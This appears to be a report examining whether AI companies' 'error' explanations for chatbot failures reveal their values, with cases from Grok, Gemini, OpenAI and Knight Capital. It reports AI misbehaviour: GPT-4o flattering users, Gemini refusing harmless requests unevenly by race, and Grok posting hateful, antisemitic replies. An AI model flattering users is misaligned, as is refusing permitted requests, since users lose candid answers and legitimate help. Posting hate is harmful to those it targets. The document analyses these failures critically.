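xAI has not explained why it retired the lines, and how much this reply helps the company depends on the reason. If staff retired them because they produced hateful answers, the company deserves credit for that, but it also knew the lines were dangerous and still left them where an update could restore them. If staff replaced them with a newer version of the same idea, the company had not changed its mind.

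The published prompt points toward the second possibility, at least for the line about offending people. The week the old wording came back, xAI's current prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The new version was more careful because it required evidence, but the company still wanted a chatbot that would say things other chatbots avoided.

This is very different from wanting a chatbot that praised Hitler. The other two operative lines were not political and show only that xAI wanted Grok to be entertaining and to fit in with the conversation around it. But the risk of such instructions was already known, because users of the same social network had taught Microsoft's Tay to post abuse nine years earlier.

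### Knight Capital's old code

Old code has caused worse accidents at companies that nobody suspects of bad motives. Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks. In 2003 it stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Two years later, engineers moved the counter that tracked when Power Peg had filled an order. They did not retest the function, which would no longer stop once an order was filled.

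In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace an old function called Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, no second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server read the setting, started Power Peg and kept sending orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes, and it ultimately lost over $460 million.

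Knight's staff also misread the cause. The failure came from the combination of an old function and a reused setting, but undoing the most recent change seemed the obvious fix. In one attempt to stop the trading, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) announced as the first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC penalized the company for lacking controls that could have prevented the trades, such as a second check on new code and safeguards against running code no longer in use. It did not need to show that anyone wanted the trades. The SEC also wrote in its order that Knight "elected to leave" Power Peg on the servers, which treats neglecting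 old code as a decision.

By this standard, xAI's explanation is closer to a confession than a defense, because it in effect admits that instructions nobody meant to use reached the public and that nothing stopped them for 16 hours. The cases differ in two important ways, though. Knight was subject to a specific rule about its controls, and Power Peg's behavior could not reveal anything about Knight's opinions. Grok's old instructions were partly about whom it should be willing to offend, so their content is evidence about xAI's opinions.

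### The lawmakers' charge of recklessness

On July 21, 2025, a bipartisan group of 14 senators and two representatives wrote to Musk about the posts. In the letter, which Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025) published, they called xAI's failure to take reasonable measures against hate speech "reckless, unacceptable, and antisemitic." They said Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. They also said this and the Holocaust answer in May showed "clear and significant gaps" in how xAI reviewed its products before release.

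The third adjective goes further than the lawmakers' evidence. A company can fail to guard against antisemitism because it is hostile to Jews, but also because it is in a hurry. Whether xAI was reckless depends on what its staff knew. They knew from the February and May incidents that unwanted instructions could reach Grok, and the company had promised better checks. But those incidents involved people editing the prompt, and xAI's staff may not have known that a code update could bring back old text. If they didn't, the company was negligent about the update.

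xAI's description of its testing makes the negligence harder to excuse. The company says that before it releases changes, it tests the whole system and its prompt against the range of personas found on X. If it tested the July 7 update this way, the tests missed a chatbot that agreed with neo-Nazis, who are among the personas one would most expect such tests to include. If it did not, the update escaped the company's standard procedure. xAI has not said which.

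The lawmakers asked whether xAI had followed a different process for the July 4 update and whether any test had shown signs of antisemitism, and they set a deadline of August 11. Their questions about specific releases did not cover the July 7 code change, so xAI could have answered those questions truthfully without discussing the update it blamed.

The charge of recklessness fits the next day better. xAI says it noticed the "undesired responses" on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately, but it did not disable the account until 3:13 p.m., so Grok could keep posting for more than three hours after the company knew something was wrong. Knight had also stayed connected to the market while its engineers looked for the fault, and the SEC criticized it for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. xAI may at first have seen only a few odd replies.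 But once its staff had seen Grok praising Hitler, they could have turned it off without knowing which line was responsible.

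## Testing and review as choices: Google's Gemini images

The error explanation's third premise is that a result nobody chose or foresaw is no evidence of anybody's values. Google relied on a similar premise in February 2024, after its Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse Nazis. Critics asked how the company could have failed to foresee those pictures and whether that failure showed what its staff cared about, though few thought Google had wanted the pictures.

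### What Gemini drew and how Google explained it

Google added image generation to Gemini at the start of that month. Users soon noticed that it varied the race and sex of the people it drew, whatever the setting. According to Ian Leslie's *The Google Gemini Debacle Shows Us Why Office Politics Matters More Than Ever*, it did so for Vikings, popes, the American Founding Fathers and Nazi soldiers, and ordinary requests repeatedly produced such pictures. Users also reported that Gemini often refused to draw white people but readily drew people of other races.

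After Google stopped Gemini from drawing people at all, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained the errors in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. Raghavan wrote that the tuning had not allowed for cases that "should clearly not show a range," and that over time the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. He said of the outcome, "This wasn't what we intended."

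Google admitted that it had chosen the tuning, rather than blaming a rogue employee or old code as xAI did. It denied only that it had chosen the results, so its defense depends almost entirely on the third premise.

The second fault also doesn't fully explain the refusals users reported. A model that had simply become too cautious about race should have refused to draw a Black family about as often as a white one. If users were right that it mainly refused to draw white people, something made its caution uneven, and Raghavan did not say what.

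Google's cofounder Sergey Brin gave a shorter explanation about a week later. He said that the company had "definitely messed up," mostly through "not thorough testing," according to *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Brin also said that Google did not know why its model leaned left in many cases but had not intended it to, and that anyone who tested ChatGPT or Grok deeply would find answers that felt far left too. The general lean may have been unintentional, since it can come from training data that nobody selected for its politics. But Google itself added the instruction to vary people's ethnicity.

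### Who approved it

The statistician Nate Silver thought Google's account missed the point. Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed," he wrote in a post reproduced in Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter on the technology business. Silver considered a request for Vikings or professional hockey players the base case, the ordinary use that a tester tries first, and he asked how such a large company had approved a product that behaved so predictably. If he is right, Google can't rely much on the third premise, because a company that tells a program to vary the ethnicity of everyone it draws, without exceptions, should expect it to do so when a user asks for Vikings.

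Thompson blamed Google's culture. He had first suspected that the company was timid, so afraid of bad press that it would rather falsify history than be accused of bias. He changed his mind after users examined Gemini's written answers. It would not help promote meat, and it gave no clear answer on whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality rules had caused more harm. He thought a timid company would not express such opinions. He cited the organizational psychologist Edgar Schein, who argued that people in a company do not debate its most basic assumptions and so find them very hard to change. Thompson wanted Google to remove employees who used its power for politics and the managers who had let them, possibly including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

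His evidence about the culture only weakly supports his conclusion. Apart from Gemini's answers, it is mainly a leaked video in which Google executives expressed dismay at the result of the 2016 election. Google replied at the time that nobody in the meeting had suggested letting politics affect its products. The video makes it plausible that many people at Google shared an outlook, but not that this outlook determined how a team tested an image generator eight years later. Mind Matters' *Former Googlers Weren’t Shocked by Gemini* quotes a broader claim that a former Google researcher made to The Free Press, that the model is "just a series of decisions that humans have made." That is also true of a model with no political slant, so it doesn't help us decide between bias and carelessness.

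Leslie thought that Google had worked hard to remove anything racist or misogynist, but had worried only about what a progressive might find offensive and "probably didn't even notice" what seemed odd or wrong to everybody else. He suspected that the loudest people had too much influence because many fairly apolitical employees kept quiet, rather than because Google was full of activists.

Leslie assumed that Google must have tested the product relentlessly, but Brin said that it had not. If Leslie is right, testers saw a Black Viking and did not report a fault, which would be fairly good evidence of shared assumptions, like the laughter of the employees who watched the invented news chatbot insult farmers. If Brin is right, perhaps nobody typed the word "Viking", and we would learn only what people thought of trying. Google has not published its list of tests, so outsiders do not know who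 is right.

### What a test plan lists

Even on Brin's account, critics can argue that the gap in testing is evidence of Google's values. Testing takes time, so staff choose to test for the failures they fear. Raghavan named some of these when he said Google had tuned the feature to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures and pictures of real people. If a failure is missing from such a list, the company seems not to have feared it.

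How much a possible failure worries people depends on both how likely they think it is and how bad they think it would be. Suppose a team ranks possible failures by multiplying the two, then tests from the top of the list until it runs out of time.

| Possible failure | Chance, as the team sees it | Harm, as the team sees it | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doctor is a white man | 50% | 60 | 30 |
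| A convincing fake photo of a politician | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| Medieval kings of the wrong race (first team) | 60% | 5 | 3 |
| Medieval kings of the wrong race (second team) | 1% | 300 | 3 |

The first team expects the historical error but thinks it trivial, while the second thinks it would be a disaster but is very unlikely. Both teams leave testing for it until last, and if time runs out first, both release the same faulty product. A third team that never thought of the error would release it too. Only the first team's plan reveals low concern about historical accuracy; the second team misjudged how likely the error was.

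Silver's point about the base case makes the second team's forecast hard to believe. Nobody who had read an instruction to vary everyone's ethnicity and briefly considered requests for pictures of medieval kings would put the chance of an error at 1%. Google's team therefore probably either thought the error unimportant or did not think about it.

If they thought it unimportant, their reason may not have been ideological. In 2015 Google Photos had labeled a picture of two Black people as gorillas, and the company had good reason to fear another such scandal. One of Leslie's readers compared Google to someone on a tightrope with a six-foot drop on one side and a sixty-foot drop on the other. Google would rather be mocked as too "woke" for a week than called racist for years, so in its hurry it leaned too far toward the shorter drop. A manager with no sympathy for progressive politics might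 have made the same calculation. On this reading, the test plan shows whose anger Google feared. That fear is a priority in the sense used in this report, but it is not a belief about history or race.

### Forgetting a birthday

The other possibility is that the error never crossed anyone's mind. Philosophers disagree about whether such a lapse reflects a person's values. Angela Smith began "Responsibility for Attitudes" (2005) with her own failure to remember a close friend's birthday. She had not decided to ignore it or meant to hurt her friend, yet when she realized she had forgotten, she was mortified and phoned to apologize. Smith thought the apology made sense because what we notice and remember normally depends on what we judge important. She wrote that our moral practices presuppose "the activity of evaluative judgment" and not the activity of choice (quoted in Schmitt 2011, *Mental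 Agency and Attributionist (or “Real Self”) Accounts of Moral Responsibility*).

Levy writes that Smith and Thomas Scanlon, unlike Watson, think responsibility depends entirely on what an act expresses. On their view, a company cannot escape criticism just by showing that nobody chose to leave out a test, if the omission reflects what its staff thought mattered.

In *Salience and what matters*, Archer gives an example close to Leslie's complaint. You are at a political rally, listening to a speaker you strongly agree with. The central argument contains an obvious logical error. You are paying attention and usually reason well, but you don't notice the error because you are so convinced of the conclusion that it doesn't occur to you to check. In the same way, reviewers who were sure that showing a range of people was right might not have asked where it would be wrong.

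Santiago Amaya's work on slips suggests the opposite. In a slip, someone intends to do one thing and inadvertently does another. *Out of Habit* mentions people who write last year's date on a check in early January, even though they know what year it is. *The Argument from Slips* compares slips to optical illusions, since competent people fall short of what they intend and cannot tell at the time that anything is wrong.

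People also slip when they care enormously. According to *Responsibility for Forgetting*, by Murray, Murray and colleagues, an average of 37 children a year had died of heatstroke in the United States since 1998 because their parents forgot them in hot cars. One father, Brett Cavaliero, forgot to stop at his daughter's daycare on a morning when his wife, who normally took her, had an early meeting. Parents in such cases are often breaking a routine and rushing to work. It would be absurd as well as cruel to infer that they did not value their children. Smith could reply that she is describing what lapses normally reveal, and that one lapse is weak evidence. But then we need a way to tell which lapses are revealing.

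Murray and colleagues tested how ordinary people judge forgetting. Participants read about Randy, who promises his wife that he will buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake and then drives past the shop. The researchers varied whether he wanted to get the ingredients or didn't much care, and how much stress he was under. Participants blamed him slightly more when he didn't care, and less when he was under stress. The researchers had wrongly predicted that caring would make no difference, because on the theory they favored, responsibility depends on whether someone was capable of doing better. In the second study, stress made a much larger difference than caring.

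In seven experiments with 6,181 participants, *Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) found that people who attributed a failure to forgetting usually received more blame, because others thought they could and should have prevented it. Forgetting reduced blame when the person had made an effort to remember or had a cognitive impairment. The experiments show how people assign blame, which may differ from how they should. They suggest that a company that says "We never thought of that" will sound worse unless it can also show that it tried hard to anticipate problems.

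A company's lapses are also less like momentary slips than an individual's are, because a test plan exists for weeks and many people can read it and add to it. Schmitt objects that theories like Smith's may hold people responsible for attitudes that merely happen to them. This objection is serious when someone forgets a birthday, but it is weaker when applied to a company, whose managers decide who writes the test plan, how long they have, and whether to invite outsiders who might think of other failures.

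Habit may still explain part of what happened at Google. People who have just moved sometimes drive toward their old house by mistake. A team used to image generators that drew everyone as white might similarly have kept checking for that problem after its own tuning had created the opposite one. That would be an understandable slip, but the team would have had weeks to notice it.

### Bugs as natural hazards

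An older way for companies to deny blame for failures nobody foresaw is to treat bugs as inevitable. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum observed that people in computing spoke of bugs as "natural hazards of any substantial system," which implies that nobody has to answer for them. She considered this habit one of four barriers to accountability in a society that depends on computers.

Nissenbaum returned to the subject with three coauthors in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). They point out that which errors count as avoidable can change. When programmers get better tools for finding an error, leaving it in becomes negligent. Machine learning can make some errors inevitable again, because even a good statistical model makes mistakes. They imagine a system that detects skin cancer with a promised accuracy of 94%. Its developers can fairly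 say that they expected some wrong diagnoses. But if accuracy falls well below 94% after release, they may also blame a bug when the real cause is that they trained the system on the wrong patients.

Raghavan used both kinds of language. He named the tuning as a cause, which admits that people at Google did something wrong. Later in the same post he said that all large language models hallucinate, meaning they sometimes get things wrong, and that he could not promise Gemini would never embarrass anyone again. That is true, but Gemini drew the diverse Vikings because Google had tuned it to show a range of people without specifying when it shouldn't, not because it hallucinated.

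In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA, after years of warning signs, came to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analyzed it and concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and the flights continued. Later flights came back with more damage, and each safe return made the next decision easier to defend. The night before the 1986 launch, engineers at the contractor that built the boosters argued that the weather was too cold to launch. NASA officials challenged them, and the contractor's managers overruled their own engineers.

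Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, while the risk they considered acceptable had shifted a little at a time. She called this the normalization of deviance. She had expected to find managers who knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

Her account is a problem for anyone who infers a company's values directly from its safeguards. It would be unfair to say that NASA's engineers cared little about astronauts' lives. No one there decided that the schedule mattered more than the crew, yet the organization acted as if someone had. We might say NASA had a revealed priority that none of its members held, much as List's court can reach a verdict that none of its judges accepts.

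If something similar happened with Gemini, testers would have seen a few odd pictures early on, judged them harmless and stopped finding them odd. There is no public evidence that this happened at Google. The pattern better fits the invented news company, where managers let teams skip reviews until skipping them was normal.

### OpenAI's flattering update

The GPT-4o release of April 2025 is more informative than the Gemini case because OpenAI described its own checks. OpenAI's failure to test for flattery and its decision to overrule testers' unease look worse because staff had for some time been discussing the risk that GPT-4o would flatter people, and the company's published rules for its models already prohibited flattery.

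In OpenAI's favor, the update had done well in automated tests. The company later called the release the wrong decision, and promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release, even when trial users liked the model.

OpenAI said that it wanted its models to be candid, and people there had thought about the danger that a model would please users dishonestly. But the test plan for this release measured whether users were pleased and had no way to detect that dishonesty, so when the two aims conflicted, the company had a measurement for only one. It's fair to conclude that OpenAI put users' approval ahead of candor in this release, whatever its rules said.

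Hardly anyone accused OpenAI of believing chatbots should flatter people, and its quick withdrawal of the update suggests it didn't believe this. Critics of Gemini were much more willing to infer Google's beliefs from a missing test, perhaps because race, unlike flattery, is a political subject, but the same reasoning should apply in both cases.

### Finite budgets, endless inputs, hindsight and haste

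The simplest reply to the argument from testing is that no budget is large enough to test everything, so every product has gaps, and most of them mean nothing. This is true of most gaps, but anyone who makes this reply concedes that the company had to rank its tests, and critics want to discuss that ranking. The reply is also weaker when the missing test would have taken little time or effort. Raghavan himself gave "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog" as examples of requests that Gemini should follow exactly. A tester could have typed both, along with twenty historical requests, in an afternoon.

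A related reply is that users can type anything, and no team can try every possible request. Whether this excuses a company depends on how often the failure occurs. Suppose that one image request in fifty has a historical setting and that Gemini gets all of those wrong. A team that tries 150 typical requests, chosen at random, then has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad picture:

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 0.95

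If the failure occurs once in ten million requests, the team would need about 30 million tries for the same chance. The reply is therefore reasonable for a rare answer that spreads as a viral screenshot, but weak for Gemini's Vikings, which users could produce at will. In xAI's May 2025 incident, the company said that someone had circumvented review, so its test plan may have mattered little.

Hindsight is a more serious worry. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups different endings, told another group none, and asked everyone how likely each ending had been. People tended to rate the ending they had been told as more likely than the group that had heard no ending did. Silver wrote after millions had seen the pictures, so he may have overestimated how predictable they were.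 Brin's remark that Gemini was soon at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered has the same limitation, since test cases are much easier to write once the public has found examples of the failures.

One could correct for hindsight by describing the tool and its instruction to vary ethnicity to people who have never heard of the Gemini affair, then asking each of them to write down the first thirty requests they would try. If most of the lists included a historical figure, the failure was foreseeable. If hardly any did, Silver's criticism of Google was unfair. I expect most would include one, but nobody seems to have run this test. Records from before a release are even better evidence because hindsight can't have influenced them, which is why the testers' unease counts against OpenAI more than any later criticism could.

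The last reply is that Google was rushing to catch up after ChatGPT embarrassed it by becoming popular first, which would make the failure commercial rather than ideological. Haste probably does explain a good deal, including why Google used such a blunt instruction, but a team in a hurry still decides what to keep. If it has time for only ten tests out of a hundred, the deadline doesn't explain why it kept those ten. A company that says it was rushing also admits that it made speed a priority.

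### A low priority is not an endorsement

These replies weaken the argument from testing without defeating it. The third premise is too strong as companies use it, because what people fail to foresee can depend on what they were watching for. But critics often go too far when they treat a lack of testing for a failure as showing that the company wanted it. A hotel that inspects its sprinklers every month and its elevators once a year has put fire ahead of breakdowns, but this doesn't show that it wants the elevators to break down.

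Gemini's two faults support different conclusions about Google. The Nazi pictures fit poorly with Leslie's theory that the company checked for everything a progressive might find offensive, since plenty of progressives were appalled to see Black people in Nazi uniforms. If Google had tested thoroughly for their objections, it would have caught those pictures first. Google does not seem to have checked carefully for anything historical.

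The refusals are better evidence of a slant, if users described them accurately. A tester can find a lopsided refusal by making the same request twice and changing only the race. A team that worried equally about offending everyone would have had an obvious reason to run such pairs. Suppose Google's test list from January 2024 included requests for a Black family, an Asian family and a Hispanic family, but none for a white one. Google could still truthfully say that it never wanted Gemini to refuse, but the omission would partly reflect whose complaints it expected.

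## How far an error explanation should change an observer's mind

Outsiders rarely see a company's test list or the record of who edited a prompt. They usually see an outrageous answer and then a statement that blames an error, and they have to decide how much each should change their opinion of the company. Probability theory can help them judge how much weight to give new evidence, though it doesn't settle what they should think of the company to begin with.

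### An invented company and three explanations

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a careless developer's chatbot is ten times as likely to insult a political party as a careful developer's. Anyone who sees such an insult should multiply the odds that the developer is careless by ten. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of one and should not change those odds, however shocking it is.

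In an invented example, a company's chatbot posts a political insult, and an observer considers three explanations that exclude one another:

- A: The company's leaders wanted such output.
- B: No leader wanted it, but safeguards against it had a low priority.
- C: A careful company had bad luck.

Before the insult, she gives A a probability of 0.10, B 0.40 and C 0.50. She also estimates the chance that each kind of company would have such an incident within a year, at 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.02 for C. The chance under A is well below 1 because leaders who want a slanted chatbot usually want one that stays out of the news. She then multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance:

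A: 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03
B: 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08
C: 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01

These add up to 0.12. She divides each by that total to get her new probabilities, and she can repeat the procedure whenever she learns something else.

| What the observer knows | A: leaders wanted it | B: low priority | C: bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| One incident | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| One incident and a statement blaming an error | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
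| Two independent incidents | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| One incident and verified logs of an edit that evaded a working review | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

The statement barely changes the observer's view because nearly every company in this position would make it. She puts the probability that a company would make it at 0.90 under A and B and 0.95 under C, a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 in the careful company's favor.

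The logs, which an outside examiner has confirmed, are much stronger evidence. They show that an edit got past a review process that normally worked. A company whose leaders wanted the insult, or that seldom reviewed anything, could rarely produce such records. She therefore puts the probability of such logs at 0.05 under A, 0.10 under B and 0.60 under C.

Critics overstate their case when they treat the insult as proof of intent, because the odds are still three to one against malice (A). The incident is only one and a half times as likely under malice as under neglect (B), so it is weak evidence for one over the other. It weakens the case of the company's defenders more. The observer first thought a careful company was the most likely explanation, but the insult lowers its probability from 0.50 to 0.08. The verified logs raise it only to 0.39, still below neglect. The logs help the leaders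 more, because they return the probability of malice to its initial 0.10.

A second insult nearly rules out C, but only if it is independent of the first. If the same leftover instruction caused both, the second shows little except that the company failed to find the fault.

People with other starting points will reach other conclusions from the same facts.

| Observer | Start (A / B / C) | After one incident | After the logs as well |
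|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.02 / 0.18 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.62 / 0.28 | 0.02 / 0.27 / 0.71 |
| Suspicious | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.65 / 0.34 / 0.01 | 0.45 / 0.48 / 0.07 |

Neither observer is reasoning badly. After seeing the logs, the trusting observer largely regains trust in the company, while the suspicious one is undecided between malice and neglect. The company's statement alone would change neither observer's estimate by much more than one percentage point.

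The chances are also guesses. A popular chatbot gives so many replies that it may embarrass even a careful company fairly often. If the chance of an incident under C were 0.10 instead of 0.02, the original observer would assign 0.19 to A, 0.50 to B and 0.31 to C after one insult. People who defend a company by saying that these things happen to everyone are arguing for a higher chance under C, and they could support their case by showing how often such incidents happen to companies with good safeguards.

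### Cheap statements and checkable ones

An observer learns little from a company saying "This does not reflect our values" if the company could say it just as easily when it is false. The psychologists Jones and Harris (1967) give a similar example in *The Attribution of Attitudes*. If everyone favored prohibition, and you knew this, you would learn nothing about a man by watching him vote for it.

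In February 2025, xAI's Igor Babuschkin told a critic of the instruction that protected Musk, "You are over-indexing on an employee pushing a change to the prompt," according to Al-Sibai in *Elon Musk’s Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources*. Over-indexing means giving one piece of evidence too much weight. Given the numbers above, he had a point about intent. But he also asked people to rely on his assurance that Musk had not been involved, which a company has reason to give whether or not it is true.

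A statement is more informative if it includes details that outsiders could disprove, such as the exact wording of an edit, the minute it went live or the name of the person who approved it. A company that is lying takes a risk by giving such details. xAI's July 2025 account, which Willison reproduced, quoted the lines the company blamed, so it deserves more weight than the vaguer statement from May.

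Admissions that hurt the company are also fairly credible. OpenAI disclosed that some testers had felt uneasy about the update that made its model flatter users. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this, and it made the release look worse. A company trying only to protect itself would probably have left it out, so the rest of OpenAI's account is easier to believe.

A company's failure to produce logs can also count against it. In the invented example, the chance of producing no verified logs was 0.40 for a careful company (C), 0.95 under A and 0.90 under B. If no logs ever appear, the probability of C falls from 0.08 to 0.04. It doesn't fall to zero because a careful company's lawyers may object to publication, or the logs may contain customers' data. The drop would be larger for a company known for publishing its logs whenever they help it.

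### Do the errors lean toward the owner?

Critics often point to the direction of a company's errors. If the errors were pure accidents, about as many might displease the owner as please him, and the chance that four in a row please him would be 1 in 16. If 90% of the company's errors pleased him, the chance would be about 2 in 3, so the likelihood ratio is 10.5. Such a run is strong evidence against bad luck, but it doesn't show that he ordered anything, because employees who guess at his wishes will produce the same pattern.

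Accidental errors may not split evenly between those that favor a developer's views and those that go against them. When the psychologist Jordan Peterson complained of "woke" answers from Grok, Musk replied that it had trained on an internet "overrun with woke nonsense," according to TechCentral. If he is right, Grok's accidental errors should go against his views more often than not, and a run of errors in his favor would be even harder to explain by chance.

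Grok's record is mixed.

| Date | What happened | Pleasing to Musk? | Known cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Grok answered that Trump and Musk deserved the death penalty | No | No edit known |
| February 2025 | Grok ignored sources that said Musk and Trump spread misinformation | Yes | Prompt edit |
| May 2025 | Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | Yes, in subject | Prompt edit |
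| June 2025 | Grok said right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly | No | No edit known |
| July 2025 | Users noticed more conservative answers | Yes | xAI had just changed Grok |
| November 2025 | Grok lavished praise on Musk | Yes | Disputed; Musk blamed users |
| November 2026 | Grok confirmed that Musk had replied to a Nazi account | No | No edit known |

The July entry is based on reports like those in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Grok's praise of Hitler the same week is harder to classify because it came after Musk had asked for politically incorrect claims, but went far beyond that request and embarrassed him.

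The last column shows that in most of the cases that pleased Musk, somebody at xAI had recently changed something, whereas the answers that displeased him had no such known cause. Platformer noticed a similar contrast in May 2025, when Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues until someone intervened. This pattern is better evidence for the critics than a count of the rows, which settles little, because stray answers, unlike edits, may not reflect anyone's choice. A defender could reply that correcting a left-leaning chatbot requires pushing it to the right, so the direction of the edits partly reflects where the model started.

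All these examples went viral, which makes them a poor sample. Suppose a chatbot has no slant and makes 100 political errors, 50 that favor its owner and 50 that go against him. If journalists and users notice 10% of the first group and 2% of the second, the public will hear of five errors that favor him and one that doesn't. Selection can also work the other way, since people enjoy watching a chatbot contradict its owner. The November 2026 exchange could have been reported as either kind of story. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Musk asked Grok about a meme that played down the Atlantic slave trade, and that Grok rated it "mostly accurate" before another user got it to identify the account behind the meme as a Nazi's.

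Systematic samples avoid this problem. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. The Grokipedia version read as if a more conservative author had written it for nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. Among the 1,022 politicians with congressional voting records, the more conservative the politician was, the more conservative the author seemed, and this relationship was about twice as steep as on Wikipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies had moved further left. Someone who saw only the Republican biographies would miss this and conclude that Grokipedia favors the right. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee spent money got no extra help, though a slant in his favor might have shown up there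 first.

An experiment on voting advice gives critics more support. In October 2026, the research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times each, and told them not to hedge. The Taiwanese journalist 林 analyzed the published data in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026). Grok picked a major-party candidate in 1,038 of its 1,437 answers, and 952 of those picks (92%) were Republicans. GPT picked one in 1,111 answers, and 1,082 of those picks (97%) were Democrats. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reports that the models also differed starkly in their sources and search patterns.

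Search may explain much of Grok's result. When the researchers turned search off and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. As 林 notes, this version changed two things at once, so it can't show which one mattered. The public chat apps of both companies refused the original question, so ordinary users would not have received this advice.

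Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok relied partly on conservative sources and that researchers found extra, invisible instructions in some of its queries. The lean is somebody's choice if those instructions steer Grok toward such sources, but they are irrelevant if they only set the date or the format of the answer. Grok doesn't always use conservative outlets. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced the sources five models used when voters asked about that year's Senate races, and found that Grok drew heavily on the New York Times.

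### Instructions that xAI gave its trainers

The guidance for the people who rate and correct Grok's answers is the most important evidence about xAI that doesn't come from an incident. Snoswell reports that documents obtained by Business Insider told them to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture." The documents also said that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. According to Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, reviewers had instructions to challenge the chatbot's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

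The Bloomberg columnist Lee quotes an xAI worker's remark from Business Insider: "The general idea seems to be that we're training the MAGA version of ChatGPT." The word "seems" suggests that this was the worker's interpretation, not a quotation from a manager. But the remark shows how the guidance looked to someone who had to apply it, and an employee who understood it this way might well expect xAI to welcome an edit that favored Trump.

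xAI's guidance warning raters about "woke ideology" is strong evidence that the company cared which way Grok leaned, because a company with no interest in its chatbot's politics would be very unlikely to give such a warning. It is weaker evidence that xAI wanted a right-wing chatbot, because a company that wanted a neutral one and thought its model leaned left might have given similar warnings. The two aims would be easier to tell apart if the guidance also told raters to look for right-wing slogans.

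Neither aim amounts to wanting praise for Hitler. In the invented example, A is the claim that leaders wanted such output. This guidance can make A more probable only for the kind of output it encouraged, so it is more relevant to a sneer at progressives than to antisemitism.

An observer must also avoid counting the guidance twice. If she set her starting probability for A at 0.30 because she had read about the guidance, she can't use it again after an incident to raise that probability.

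### How people judge in practice

People don't usually reason this way, and psychologists have found several ways they depart from it. Jones and Harris gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a politics exam. Some read a defense of Castro and others an attack on him. They also saw the exam question, which either assigned the writer a side or left the choice open. The students then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

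When the writer had chosen the side, the average estimate was 59.6 for the defense and 17.4 for the attack. When the instructor dictated the side, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9, but they should have been the same if an assigned essay reveals nothing about its writer. The students allowed for the assignment, but apparently not enough. Researchers replicated this result for over 30 years and found it with other topics, according to Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*. Readers who learn that a faulty instruction produced a chatbot's rant will probably still treat the rant as a sign of what its maker believes.

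Observers may have some reason to infer a writer's attitude from an assigned essay. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, used a probability calculation to work out when such an essay reveals nothing about that attitude. The instructor must have picked the side without regard to the writer's opinion, and the pressure to comply must be equally strong whatever the writer thinks. Otherwise, the essay is evidence of the writer's attitude.

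Jennings assumed that a writer under pressure aims for a compromise:

expected position = a × (1 − s) + p × s

The model predicts the position a writer will aim for from the writer's attitude, the position requested and the strength of the pressure (from 0 to 1). A writer at −2 who is asked for +2 under a pressure of 0.5 will aim for 0. If the essay comes out at +2, the writer was probably less opposed than assumed. Jennings tested the model on 127 students, and their guesses about an essay's author fitted it well. Their conclusions were consistent with their assumptions, although the assumptions may have been wrong.

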